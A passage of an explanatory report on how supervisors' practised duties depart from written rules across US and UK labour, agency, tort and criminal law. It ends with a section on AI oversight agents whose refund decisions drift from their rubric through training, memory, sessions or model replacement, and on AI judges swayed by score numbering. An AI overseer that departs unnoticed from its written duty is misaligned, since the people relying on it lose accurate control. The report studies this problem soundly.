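Section 2(11) of the Act lists 12 powers over other employees, including hiring, disciplining and assigning them. A supervisor must have authority to use at least one of these powers, or effectively recommend its use, in the employer's interest and with independent judgment. This definition is much narrower than the idea of a delegated supervisor. A food inspector checks other people's work, but she would not qualify unless she also had one of these powers over her fellow employees.

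Employers cannot turn someone into a supervisor by writing a job description. In *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which applies the National Labor Relations Act, explained that it looks at the authority people actually have and the work they actually do. Its *G4S Regulated Security Solutions* decision adds that titles, job descriptions and similar "paper authority" prove nothing without other evidence. Courts have followed the same approach. SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, reports that a federal appeals court ruled that an employer could not treat 44 airport fuelling workers as supervisors under the Act, even though they all had "supervisor" in their job titles. Vorys (2012), a law firm, describes another case about nurses whose job descriptions let them discipline, hire and transfer nurse aides. The judges found no evidence that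 the nurses were actually responsible for anyone else.

Practice does not settle the question either. According to the D.C. Circuit (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington, a supervisor must have authority but need not have used it, although "theoretical" power is not enough. A foreman who can sack people is a supervisor even if he has never needed to do it, but probably not if his managers would overrule him whenever he tried.

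If no one has exercised a power, the record doesn't show whether the power is real but unused or exists only on paper. Whoever claims that someone is a supervisor has to prove it, so a lack of examples usually hurts the employer. Vorys (2017) describes an employer whose job description clearly gave certain staff the power to discipline and dismiss others. The job had existed for only about three and a half months when the union filed its petition, and the employer lost because it had no concrete examples of anyone using these powers. There may have been no occasion to use them, just as a month without welding permits doesn't show how the permit supervisor works in practice. In a case before the First Circuit (1993), the Boston appeals court, a company had described a worker's powers to him in broad terms when it hired him. An administrative judge found that this had happened "once upon a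 time" and did not match the authority the worker actually had.

*Oakwood* shows how closely the Board looks at daily work. The hospital wanted to exclude all its charge nurses, who oversee a unit during a shift, from a union of registered nurses. The Board excluded only the 12 permanent charge nurses who matched staff to patients by weighing the patients' needs against the nurses' skills. None of the 12 worked in the emergency room, where charge nurses rotated staff among areas. Other nurses took turns as charge nurse, but the hospital had not shown that they spent a regular and substantial part of their time in the role. The hospital also argued that charge nurses were supervisors because they directed other people's tasks. The Board disagreed because it found no evidence that charge nurses would face consequences if the people they directed did a task badly.

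Written instructions matter more when the Board considers independent judgment, because a person who only applies detailed rules isn't exercising any. The Eleventh Circuit's *Universal Protection Services, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026) concerned 24 lieutenants at a nuclear power station in Florida, each in charge of five to eight security guards. Company policy sorted offences into three levels and set the punishment in a table by level and number of previous offences. One lieutenant testified that he looked up the two and issued the punishment listed. Captains reviewed each disciplinary action before he issued it. The court upheld the Board's finding that the lieutenants were not supervisors.

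Campus police sergeants at Northeastern University in Boston also had a written plan. It set the usual number of officers for each area but called for sergeants to adjust the numbers as circumstances required, and they did. One sergeant, for example, planned a plainclothes patrol in response to a series of bicycle thefts. In *Northeastern University v. National Labor Relations Board*, Lynch (2025) wrote for the First Circuit that these sergeants were supervisors, and the court overturned the Board's decision.

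A supervisor who departs from detailed instructions with her superiors' permission could presumably strengthen the case that she is legally a supervisor. The NLRB wrote in *Oakwood* that a nurse with authority to make material departures from a hospital policy would be using independent judgment. If she departed from the policy secretly, she would be using judgment but would not have shown that she had any authority to do so.

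This is still the law, although its basis changed in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies. The Eleventh Circuit found *Oakwood*'s account of independent judgment consistent with its own earlier decisions and continued to use it, but in an unpublished opinion that later panels do not have to follow.

### Which duty matters for overtime pay

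US wage law gives more weight to what people do than to their job titles. The Fair Labor Standards Act generally requires employers to pay extra for overtime, but exempts certain executives whose "primary duty" is management. Under the federal regulation *Job titles insufficient* (eCFR), a title alone cannot make someone exempt.

The eCFR's *Primary duty* defines the term as the principal or most important duty that the employee performs. People who spend over half their time on management will generally meet this requirement, but other factors also matter, including how important the management work is compared with the rest, how closely the employee is supervised, and how her salary compares with the wages of people doing the ordinary work. An assistant shop manager who directs staff and manages the budget may qualify even if she spends most of the week at the till. She generally won't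 if her own manager supervises her closely and she earns little more than the cashiers. According to Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Part 541*, police officers do not become exempt merely because they also direct other people's work.

The same person can be a supervisor under one of these laws and not the other. Suppose a warehouse worker loads lorries from Monday to Thursday and runs the shift every Friday, with real power to discipline the crew. She supervises for 20% of her time, on a fixed schedule. The Board has accepted 10% to 15% as substantial, so she might lose her right to join the union. But if she earns little more than the other loaders and a manager watches her closely, her primary duty is probably loading lorries, and her employer would still owe her overtime pay.

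### When tolerated practice becomes authority

A different body of law, agency law, determines whether a supervisor has authority to commit her principal to something. The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. US courts often rely on it, although it is not legislation.

An agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, based on what her principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to act as she does. Principals can communicate through conduct as well as words. Even silence can count, if a reasonable person who disagreed would have objected. The previous *Restatement*, from 1958, stated more directly that a principal's acquiescence in a series of acts indicates that the agent may do similar things in future.

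Suppose the chemical company's handbook forbids the permit supervisor to approve overtime for contractors without the plant manager's written consent, but she has approved it herself every month for two years. Each invoice shows the overtime and her signature, and the manager has read and paid all 24 without complaint. When she next approves overtime, she probably has actual authority, because she can reasonably conclude that he prefers finished jobs to strict compliance with the handbook. The company would have to pay the contractor and would struggle to show that she had exceeded her authority.

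The manager's knowledge is essential. If the invoices showed only a total, paying them would have communicated nothing about overtime, and the ban would stand. Even if all her colleagues approved overtime too, that would not give the supervisor authority to do so unless someone with the power to relax the ban knew about it. She also could not rely on the manager's silence if he had already told her to stop.

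English courts reach similar results. In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1967), a company's chairman regularly committed it to contracts and told the board afterwards. The board had never appointed him managing director, but it let him act as one. When the company denied that two of his promises bound it, the Court of Appeal held that the directors' acquiescence had given him actual authority to make them.

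Under the *Restatement*, an agent has apparent authority to bind her principal if an outsider reasonably believes she has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Suppose the plant manager emails the supervisor on Monday that he will enforce the ban from now on. She reads the email, which ends her actual authority, but on Tuesday she approves overtime for the usual contractor, who doesn't know about the email. The contractor can point to 24 invoices the company has already paid, so the company probably has to pay this one too. But the supervisor has disobeyed an instruction and may be liable to the company for the cost.

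A new contractor would have a weaker claim, because the company has never paid that contractor for overtime she approved. Her assurance that she was allowed to approve overtime would not be enough. A contractor who had seen Monday's email would have no claim based on apparent authority.

Authority matters less if the people working late are the company's own hourly staff. US wage regulations require employers to pay for work they know about or have reason to believe is happening, and a written ban does not protect an employer that fails to enforce it. In other areas of law, employers can also be liable for acts they have forbidden.

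### When common practice counts as reasonable care

In a negligence case, a supervisor can lose even if she had full authority, because the court asks whether she took reasonable care. American courts have held at least since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a practice can be unreasonable even if everyone in the industry follows it.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather reports that would have led careful masters to take shelter. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held the owners of these tugs liable. He accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must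 decide what is required.

The case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but US courts apply its reasoning to negligence in general. The current *Restatement* on torts treats compliance with custom as evidence of reasonable care and departure from custom as evidence of negligence, though neither is conclusive.

In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested how a court might judge a precaution without relying on custom. Someone is negligent if the burden of the precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

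B < P × L

Suppose skipping the site visit causes one accident in every 10,000 permits, as in the earlier example. If an average accident costs $1 million, the expected harm from skipping the visit is $100 per permit. A visit costs $20 of the supervisor's time, so she should make it even if no other supervisor in the industry does. Courts rarely have figures this good, and many do not use the formula explicitly.

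English law gives more protection to professionals. John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, suffered fractures in 1954 when a doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint. Doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

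The test allows for several acceptable practices, but it could also let a profession excuse itself. The House of Lords addressed this risk in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), in which a two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when nurses called her. The case depended on whether every competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into his airway, and the experts disagreed. The Lords held that a court can reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, but expected this to be rare. They found the opinion supporting the doctor logical, and the family lost.

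English courts also apply *Bolam* to other skilled professions, so an auditor might use it to defend a practice that differed from her firm's manual. She would need evidence that responsible auditors accept the practice, and a habit confined to her own office would be unlikely to qualify. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish appeal, the UK Supreme Court stopped applying the test to the disclosure of risks, holding that doctors must tell patients about material risks whatever other doctors usually disclose. But in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) it kept the test for deciding which treatments are reasonable options.

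For ordinary employers, English judges often start from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), which the Supreme Court applied in a 2011 case about factory noise. Under *Stokes*, an employer may follow a general practice that has continued for a substantial period "without mishap", unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. This rule gives a clean record some legal weight, though a whole industry's record is much better evidence about rare accidents than one plant's.

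The difference between the two countries is also smaller than *T.J. Hooper* and *Bolam* suggest. Many US states have traditionally let medical custom set the standard for doctors. In 2024, the American Law Institute approved a restatement of medical malpractice law that gives custom less control, but states are free to ignore the restatement.

### When an employer's own rule is stricter than the law

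The chemical company's form requires five checks. If its supervisor makes only three and a welder is hurt, the welder's lawyer will want the jury to see the form. US courts generally agree that breaking an employer's own rule is not automatically negligence, but they differ on how far a jury may rely on the rule.

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in the garden department of a Wal-Mart in Indiana. The jury saw Wal-Mart's staff manual, and the trial judge said the jury could treat its rules as evidence of what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court reversed the verdict. It reasoned that the law sets the standard of care, and that a company may ask its staff to do more than the law requires or may misjudge what it requires.

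New York is stricter about such evidence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman sued after a man returning to his seat in the dark lost his balance and injured her. She relied partly on the opera house's own rules for ushers. The state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule cannot be evidence of negligence if the rule requires more than reasonable care.

The usual argument for limiting this evidence is that employers would otherwise write less demanding rules, or none. But an internal rule can show that the employer knew about a hazard and thought the precaution was practical. Indiana's approach lets a jury use the form for this purpose without treating it as the legal standard. New York's approach can be awkward to apply, because a judge may have to decide what reasonable care requires before deciding whether the rule is relevant evidence of it.

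A rule that looks internal may also be a legal requirement. If the chemical plant were in the United States, federal workplace safety regulations would require the person responsible for authorising the welding to inspect the area first. By signing from her desk, the supervisor would be breaking the law as well as the company's rule, and neither her colleagues' habits nor her manager's approval would change that. The same regulation does not require her to return before closing the permit, so the second visit may be only a company rule.

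## Who answers in law for practice that contradicts the written rule

If a contractor's welder is burned because the supervisor signed the permit from her desk, the chemical company will probably point out that its form told her to visit the site. How much this helps depends on the kind of case. A private employer usually has to compensate the victim anyway. A US city is liable under federal civil-rights law only if the practice amounted to its own policy or custom. A US employer contesting a workplace-safety fine has a defence if it made serious efforts to enforce its rule.

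### Acts the employer had forbidden

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. The leading English case on forbidden acts is *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862). A driver caused an accident by steering his omnibus across the path of a rival company's, although his employer had given him a card that banned racing and obstruction. The trial judge told the jury that the company was liable if the driver had acted for its purposes, but not if he had acted for his own. The jury found against the company, and the higher court agreed that it was liable despite the card. One of its judges, Mr Justice Willes, reasoned that employers could otherwise escape liability by giving their staff secret instructions.

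In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a civil-rights case, the U.S. Supreme Court described two common justifications for vicarious liability. Employers who bear the cost of accidents may find ways to prevent them, and making employers pay spreads the cost across the community, as insurance does. Both justifications apply whether or not the employer banned the act. The omnibus company could have watched its drivers, sacked those who raced, and covered the cost of any remaining accidents through its fares.

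A ban protects an employer from liability if it limits what the employee's job is, not just how to do it. Commercial Motor's *Master Liable for All Servant's Acts* (1953) reports a senior judge's explanation that an employer is liable for an unauthorised act if it can be regarded as a way of doing authorised work. In that case, a garage hand whose job was to push vehicles out of the way drove one instead, against orders, and his employer was liable. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a bus conductor, whose job did not include moving vehicles, drove a bus a short distance in a garage against his instructions. The Court of Appeal held that the ban defined the limits of his job, so his employer was not liable.

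The permit supervisor's job is to issue permits, and the instruction to visit the site concerns how she does it. The company would therefore be liable if she carelessly skipped the visit and a welder was hurt as a result. It would have a better defence if she had tried to operate the crew's crane.

An employee's private motives can also take an act outside the job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an internal auditor published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. He had received the data as part of his work, but he published it because he had a grudge against the company.

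### Crimes against company policy

US federal courts apply a similar rule to many crimes. In one case, hotels and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions. It asked hotel suppliers to contribute 1% of their revenue from member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from suppliers that refused. This kind of boycott is illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. One hotel company, Western International, said its policy was to choose suppliers only on price, quality and service. Its Portland manager and his assistant testified they had twice told their purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The agent confirmed this but admitted he had threatened a supplier because he was angry with its representative.

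The appeals court upheld the company's conviction in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (Browning, 1972). Browning reasoned that staff are unlikely to take a general instruction to obey competition law seriously when their superiors are pressing them for profits. This is close to Zohar's distinction between formal and enacted priorities. Browning added that the company keeps the profits from a violation, while the individuals responsible are hard to identify in a large, decentralised business. A company that can be convicted has a reason to make sure its staff obey. The company could not escape liability by issuing instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

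The argument about profits does not fit this purchasing agent very well, if he was telling the truth about his anger. But he had complete authority over which suppliers the hotel used, so his threat had the hotel's full buying power behind it. A more serious objection is that a company can be convicted under the rule even if it tried hard to prevent the crime. US prosecutors consider a company's compliance efforts when deciding whether to charge it, which reduces the problem but leaves a lot to their discretion. Browning also relied partly on most Sherman Act offences not requiring specific intent, so his reasoning is less persuasive for crimes that do.

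### Custom as a city's own policy

Section 1983, a US statute from 1871, allows people to sue those who violate their constitutional rights under the authority of a state law, regulation, "custom, or usage". In *Monell*, the Supreme Court held that people can sue cities and other local governments under the statute, but that a city is liable only if its own policy or custom was the "moving force" behind the violation, not merely because it employs someone who broke the law.

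The Court accepted that a custom could count without formal approval. It quoted Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote in 1940 that established ways of carrying out policy are "often tougher and truer law than the dead words of the written text".

The gap between written and practised duties therefore has a different effect in a civil rights suit than in an ordinary injury case. The omnibus company's liability is the same whether its driver obstructed rivals once or every day. But if a police officer violates someone's rights once, against city policy, the victim can usually sue only the officer, and may be able to sue the city as well if officers do it regularly and the city lets them.

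To win on the basis of custom, a claimant has to prove that a practice was so persistent and widespread that it practically had the force of law, and that it caused a violation of a federal right. Lower courts generally also ask whether the city's policymakers knew or should have known about the practice.

A claimant can instead blame the city's training. In 1978, police in Canton, Ohio, arrested Geraldine Harris and found her sitting on the floor of the patrol wagon when it reached the station. She answered incoherently when they asked whether she needed medical help, but they did not call a doctor. The city left such decisions to shift commanders, who had no special training in making them. In *City of Canton, Ohio v. Harris*, White (1989) wrote for the Supreme Court that a city can in some circumstances be liable for failing to train its employees.

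These circumstances are narrow. The failure has to reflect a deliberate or conscious choice by the city, and the claimant must show "deliberate indifference" to the rights of the people its employees deal with. The U.S. Supreme Court also required the missing training to be closely connected to the injury. Harris had to prove that the lack of training caused the officers' indifference to her medical needs, and showing that they could have been better trained in general would not be enough.

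According to UMKC School of Law, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor suggested two ways to prove such a case in an influential separate opinion. A plaintiff could show that the city failed to teach a clear constitutional duty that an employee was certain to need in recurring situations, or that the city knew its employees had already violated the duty in question.

### How much of a pattern a claimant must prove

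The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) made both kinds of proof harder. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison in Louisiana, 14 of them on death row. Prosecutors in New Orleans had won his conviction for attempted armed robbery without disclosing a laboratory report that showed the robber had type B blood. Thompson had type O. Because of the robbery conviction, he chose not to testify at his later murder trial, and the jury convicted him. His investigator found the report a month before his scheduled execution. A new jury acquitted him of the murder.

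The Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, a duty known as the Brady rule. Prosecutors in District Attorney Harry Connick's office testified that its policy was to hand over laboratory reports. The jury in Thompson's civil case rejected his claim that office policy had caused the Brady violation, but found that Connick had been deliberately indifferent to the need for training. It awarded Thompson $14 million.

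The Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to four. Thomas (2011), writing for the majority, held that a claimant ordinarily needs a pattern of similar violations to show that policymakers knew their training was inadequate. Louisiana courts had overturned four convictions in the previous ten years because Connick's office had withheld evidence. But none of these cases involved blood, a laboratory report or any other scientific evidence, so Thomas concluded that they had not put Connick on notice of the problem.

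*Canton* had left open the possibility that one violation might be enough if the need for training was obvious. Its example was a city that gives police officers guns and sends them after fleeing suspects without teaching them when the Constitution allows deadly force. Thomas distinguished prosecutors from these officers because prosecutors have been to law school, can look up the rules and learn on the job from senior colleagues. Nahmod Law (2011) reads his opinion as effectively requiring a pattern even when the need for training is obvious. That may slightly overstate it, since Thomas said that a single incident could still lead to liability in rare cases.

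Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the violations in Thompson's case were neither isolated nor unusual. Four prosecutors had worked on the case, and had also withheld evidence in the murder trial. Connick admitted misunderstanding the Brady rule, and other office leaders, who were responsible for training junior staff, had misunderstood it too. Ginsburg concluded that a jury could reasonably find that inattention to the rule was standard procedure.

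Her argument weakens the majority's point about learning from colleagues. The studies of police trainers suggest that new staff can learn bad habits as well as good ones from experienced colleagues. If the senior prosecutors misunderstood their duty, on-the-job training could have spread the mistake.

Violations of the Brady rule are also hard to detect, as Ginsburg pointed out, because the defence does not know what it has not received. Suppose prosecutors wrongly withhold evidence in 50 cases over ten years, and each case has a 4% chance of being discovered. On average, two will be discovered, with a 40% chance that at most one is. A claimant could then fail to prove a pattern even though the practice was common. Requiring the known violations to involve the same sort of evidence makes a pattern even harder to prove. But without some such requirement, cities could have to pay for almost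 any mistake that more training might have prevented, which would bring back the vicarious liability that *Monell* rejected.

### The misconduct defence in workplace safety

US workplace-safety law also distinguishes an isolated breach from one the employer tolerated. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, inspects workplaces and cites employers that break its standards. Vinson (2013) explains in *Comtran Group, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Labor* that the Department must prove that a standard applied, that someone broke it, that an employee was exposed to the resulting hazard, and that the employer knew or should have known of the violation.

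An employer can defend itself by showing that the violation was unpreventable employee misconduct. It must prove that it had a work rule to prevent the violation, communicated the rule adequately, took all reasonable steps to discover breaches, and enforced the rule when it found them.

The chemical company could easily satisfy some of these requirements. Its form contains the rule about visiting the site before welding starts, and it could use training records to show that it told the supervisor about the form. But if nobody ever compared the permits with the gate log, the company would struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable steps to discover that supervisors were skipping the visit. It would fail on enforcement if the plant manager had noticed the skipped visits and done nothing. The defence therefore gives principals a good reason to check what supervisors do as well as write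 rules.

*ComTran* raised the question of what happens when the supervisor himself breaks the standard. In December 2010, the company sent a two-man crew to relocate utility lines beside a road in Georgia. The supervisor, Walter Cobb, dug a safe trench about four feet deep on the first day. The project manager visited the next morning, saw no problem and left. Cobb then couldn't find the utility line, so he took down the fence that held back the pile of soil and kept digging until the trench was six feet deep, with a five-foot pile at its edge. An OSHA officer driving past saw part of Cobb's head sticking out of the trench.

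OSHA proposed penalties of $9,800, which an administrative judge reduced to $5,000 because ComTran had since improved its safety programme. The judge found that Cobb knew what he was doing and, because a supervisor's knowledge normally counts as the employer's, concluded that ComTran knew too.

The Eleventh Circuit disagreed. Vinson accepted that a supervisor who sees a subordinate breaking a rule acts as the employer's "eyes and ears", so his knowledge is the employer's. But when the supervisor breaks the rule himself, the employer may have nobody watching. If his knowledge of his own violation also counted as the employer's, proving the violation would nearly always prove the employer's knowledge. The court therefore required independent evidence, such as lax safety standards, that the employer knew of or could have foreseen the violation. It sent the case back for reconsideration.

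Four other federal appeals courts had reached similar conclusions. The Sixth Circuit had disagreed in a case about a foreman who drowned while working without protective equipment, and had treated his knowledge as his employer's.

These courts differ mainly about who has to prove what. Even if Cobb's knowledge counted as ComTran's, the company could still use the misconduct defence if it proved that its safety programme was adequate. Under the Eleventh Circuit's rule, the Department first has to produce evidence that the programme was inadequate. This could matter a good deal because the employer has most of the records.

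The decision is fairly sensible on its facts. ComTran's president testified that Cobb had attended more trench-safety classes than any other employee, and the record showed no earlier violations. The Department's only witness gave no evidence about the safety programme. But one incident cannot show whether Cobb made an exception or usually dug this way when nobody was looking. If the chemical company's supervisors all skip site visits, the Department could use the gate log to show that the company should have foreseen the next omission.

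The exception for supervisors is also narrow. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes *Quinlan*, a 2016 decision in which the Eleventh Circuit held that a supervisor's knowledge of a subordinate's violation counted as the employer's, even though the two were breaking the standard together. Haynes Boone's *11th Circuit Distinguishes ComTran Decision* reports that another employer's argument based on *ComTran* had failed in 2015. The exception therefore protects companies much less when a crew shares the habit than when a supervisor acts alone.

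### Laws that mention practice directly

In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep. A written instruction required the officer loading the vehicle deck to make sure that the doors were secure when the ship left port. The public inquiry found that officers had come to read it as requiring them only to see that someone was at the controls, ready to close the doors.

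Prosecutors charged the ferry company with manslaughter, but the judge told the jury to acquit it. English law then allowed a conviction only if the jury found that a senior individual was personally guilty and that this person's state of mind counted as the company's. Proof that many people had tolerated a practice did not meet this test. The difficulty of convicting large companies contributed to the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007.

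An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Under section 8, the jury must consider any related breach of health and safety law. It may also consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" in the organisation were likely to have encouraged that breach or led people to tolerate it.

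Under section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code, prosecutors can show that a company authorised or permitted an offence by proving that its corporate culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach. They can also do this by proving that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Corporate culture includes rules and policies, but also any attitude, course of conduct or practice in the company or in the part of it where the offence took place.

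| | Australia, section 12.3 | UK, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Offences covered | Federal offences requiring intention, knowledge or recklessness, with some exclusions | Corporate manslaughter, called corporate homicide in Scotland |
| What practice can help prove | The company's guilty state of mind | That a breach of duty was gross |
| Role of senior managers | A culture in one part of the company can be enough | Their management must be a substantial element of the breach |

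Suppose an Australian company bans bribery, but its sales staff in one country regularly bribe officials and their local managers ignore it. A court might be able to convict the company under section 12.3 even if the board knew nothing about the bribes. One relevant factor is whether the employee reasonably expected that a senior manager would have allowed the offence, so what employees infer about their superiors' priorities can count against the company.

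Under the UK provision, the jury may consider an accepted practice, but the practice alone is not enough to convict. If the chemical plant were in Britain and a welder died, the supervisors' habit of skipping site visits would help prosecutors show that the breach was gross. They would still have to show that senior management played a substantial part in the breach.

It is hard to tell how much difference either provision has made. Prosecutors have rarely relied on corporate culture under the Australian Code, so courts have had few chances to decide how much tolerance amounts to a culture. The first company convicted under the UK Act was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, fined £385,000 in 2011 after an unsupported pit collapsed and killed a young geologist. Because it is comparatively easy to trace a dangerous practice to the person in charge of a small company like Cotswold, the conviction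 is little evidence that the Act works against organisations as large as the ferry company.

### When everyone did it

An employee normally remains liable even when the employer is liable too. Commercial Motor's *Driver to refund employers damages* reports a 1954 case in which a supervisor, John Gladstone, had an accident while driving for his employer, Semtex. The company paid damages, then sued him, and the judge ordered him to repay £9,360. In *Lister v Romford Ice*, described by Commercial Motor, a lorry driver injured his father, who worked for the same company. The House of Lords held in December 1956 that the driver had to reimburse their employer. British insurers later agreed not to bring most claims of this kind, so they are now rare.

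A supervisor who breaks a written rule usually can't defend herself by saying that her colleagues broke it too. Common practice does not always prove that she took reasonable care, and it does not excuse breaking a statutory safety rule. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employees to take reasonable care for the safety of people affected by their work, so prosecutors could charge the permit supervisor herself.

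Common practice helps a supervisor more when her own employer takes action against her. In *Hadjioannou v Coral Casinos* (1981), an English employment appeal, the judges accepted that a dismissal may be unfair if the employer had led staff to believe it would overlook such conduct. If the plant manager had known for years that supervisors skipped the site visits, the company could not easily dismiss one of them for it without warning. Her superiors' acquiescence can sometimes also give her actual authority to depart from a company rule, but not to break the law.

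US officials sued for violating constitutional rights have another defence, qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless the law was clearly established at the time. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), the Supreme Court held that police had acted unconstitutionally by taking journalists into a private home while trying to arrest someone, but that the officers were immune. The Court noted that taking journalists along had apparently become common, but relied mainly on the lack of earlier rulings against bringing them into homes and on a written policy that allowed it. An officer who followed the same custom after the ruling would have had a much weaker defence.

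### When superiors are personally liable

*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) made it harder to sue US officials for practices they encouraged but took no part in. After the attacks of September 2001, federal agents arrested Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim, and held him under very restrictive conditions. He sued officials including John Ashcroft, the former attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI. He claimed that they had approved a policy of holding men like him in harsh conditions because of their race, religion or nationality.

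The Supreme Court ruled against Iqbal by five votes to four. It held that officials are liable only for their own misconduct, so Iqbal had to allege facts suggesting that Ashcroft and Mueller themselves intended to discriminate. An allegation that they knew their subordinates were discriminating and let it continue was not enough. Justice David Souter objected that the majority had in effect abolished supervisory liability in such cases, even though Ashcroft and Mueller had conceded that they would be liable if they had known of the discrimination and been deliberately indifferent to it.

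Lower courts have since read the decision in different ways. In *Starr v. Baca* (2011), the Ninth Circuit let a prisoner sue the Los Angeles County sheriff for knowingly tolerating violence by his deputies. In *Tangreti v. Bachmann* (2020), the Second Circuit held that there is no special test for supervisors, and that a prisoner had to prove that the prison supervisor herself knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. The two approaches overlap, because knowingly ignoring a danger to prisoners can itself violate the Constitution. A superior who merely tolerates discrimination by subordinates is much harder to hold liable, because discrimination claims require a discriminatory purpose.

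Some criminal laws are stricter with executives. In 1971, inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a large food chain. Its president, John Park, said that he had delegated sanitation to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so. He was fined $250. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a director or manager who consented to or connived in a company's safety offence, or whose neglect led to it, is guilty along with the company.

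### Blaming organisations and blaming people

Some lawyers worry that punishing organisations lets the people responsible escape. A company cannot go to prison, and shareholders who knew nothing about the offence may bear the cost of a fine. Browning acknowledged that some critics thought it inappropriate and ineffective to convict a company instead of the people who broke the law, especially if those people had acted without authority. In 2015, Sally Yates, then the US deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to give companies credit for cooperating only if the companies provided all the relevant facts about the individuals involved.

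The opposite worry is that organisations will scapegoat whoever was closest to the accident. Wang's lawyer made this complaint at the court-martial over the Black Hawk shootdown. Identifying the man who was asleep when the ferry sailed is much easier than deciding who let the officers' practice develop. Punishing a junior supervisor may also leave the cause in place, because if the permit supervisor has no time for site visits, her replacement won't either.

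The psychologist James Reason recommended that organisations deciding whom to blame use a substitution test, in which they ask whether other people with similar training and experience would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual is likely to obscure faults in the system. The test is a reasonable check against scapegoating, but it can excuse too much, because everyone in a group may have learned to ignore an obvious danger. For example, it would give a good excuse to all the foremen in the aircraft plant who taught new workers to use the forbidden tap.

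Both the organisation and the individual can be legally responsible. Vicarious liability lets a victim sue both. The UK's corporate manslaughter offence applies only to organisations, but prosecutors can still charge individuals with manslaughter for their own gross negligence.

The permit supervisor's responsibility should depend a lot on what her superiors knew. She ticked boxes for site visits she had not made. If the plant manager relied on those ticks, she kept him from discovering the problem. If he knew nobody made the visits and kept accepting the forms, the ticks did not mislead him, and he had more power than she did to change the practice.

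## How AI oversight agents get their norms and how far they follow written duties

The online shop gives its second AI system a rubric for holding refunds, but the rubric is only one influence on which refunds the system passes. Training shaped the system's behaviour before it read the rubric, and earlier cases, stored notes and updates may change it later. Any of these can make the practised duty differ from the written one, but some can only produce a standing gap, while others can also produce drift.

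| Channel | Can it produce a standing gap? | Can it produce drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or rubric | Yes, if the text is vague or incomplete, or its wording has unintended effects | Not while the text and the model stay the same |
| Training on human judgements | Yes, if the raters departed from their guidelines | Not until someone retrains the model |
| Current session | No, because it starts empty | Yes, but only until the session ends |
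| Stored memory | Yes, if the agent starts work with notes from elsewhere | Yes, across sessions |
| Later edits to the rubric | Yes, dating from the edit | No, because the written duty has changed |
| Retraining or replacing the model | Yes, because the new model may have its own gap | Yes, in the practice attached to the post |

If the shop lowers its limit from £50 to £30 and the system keeps approving refunds of £40, a standing gap opens, as it would if the chemical company added checks to its permit form. If the developer instead replaces the underlying model with one that is more lenient with upset customers, the result is drift under an unchanged rubric, even though the new model, like the permit supervisor's successor, has behaved this way from the start.

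Within a session, the model can reread earlier cases along with each new one, so a run of passed refunds may affect the next decision. Clearing the session should remove this effect, unless the system has saved notes about those cases.

Even a rubric that never changes can affect verdicts in ways its writer did not intend. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment that renumbered the levels of scoring scales without changing their definitions, so that 1, for example, might become the best mark instead of 5. The researchers tested 35 combinations of AI judge and benchmark, and concluded that the judges responded to the numbers as well as the definitions. A judge's verdict on one criterion can also change depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this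 rubric interference.

### Training on human judgements

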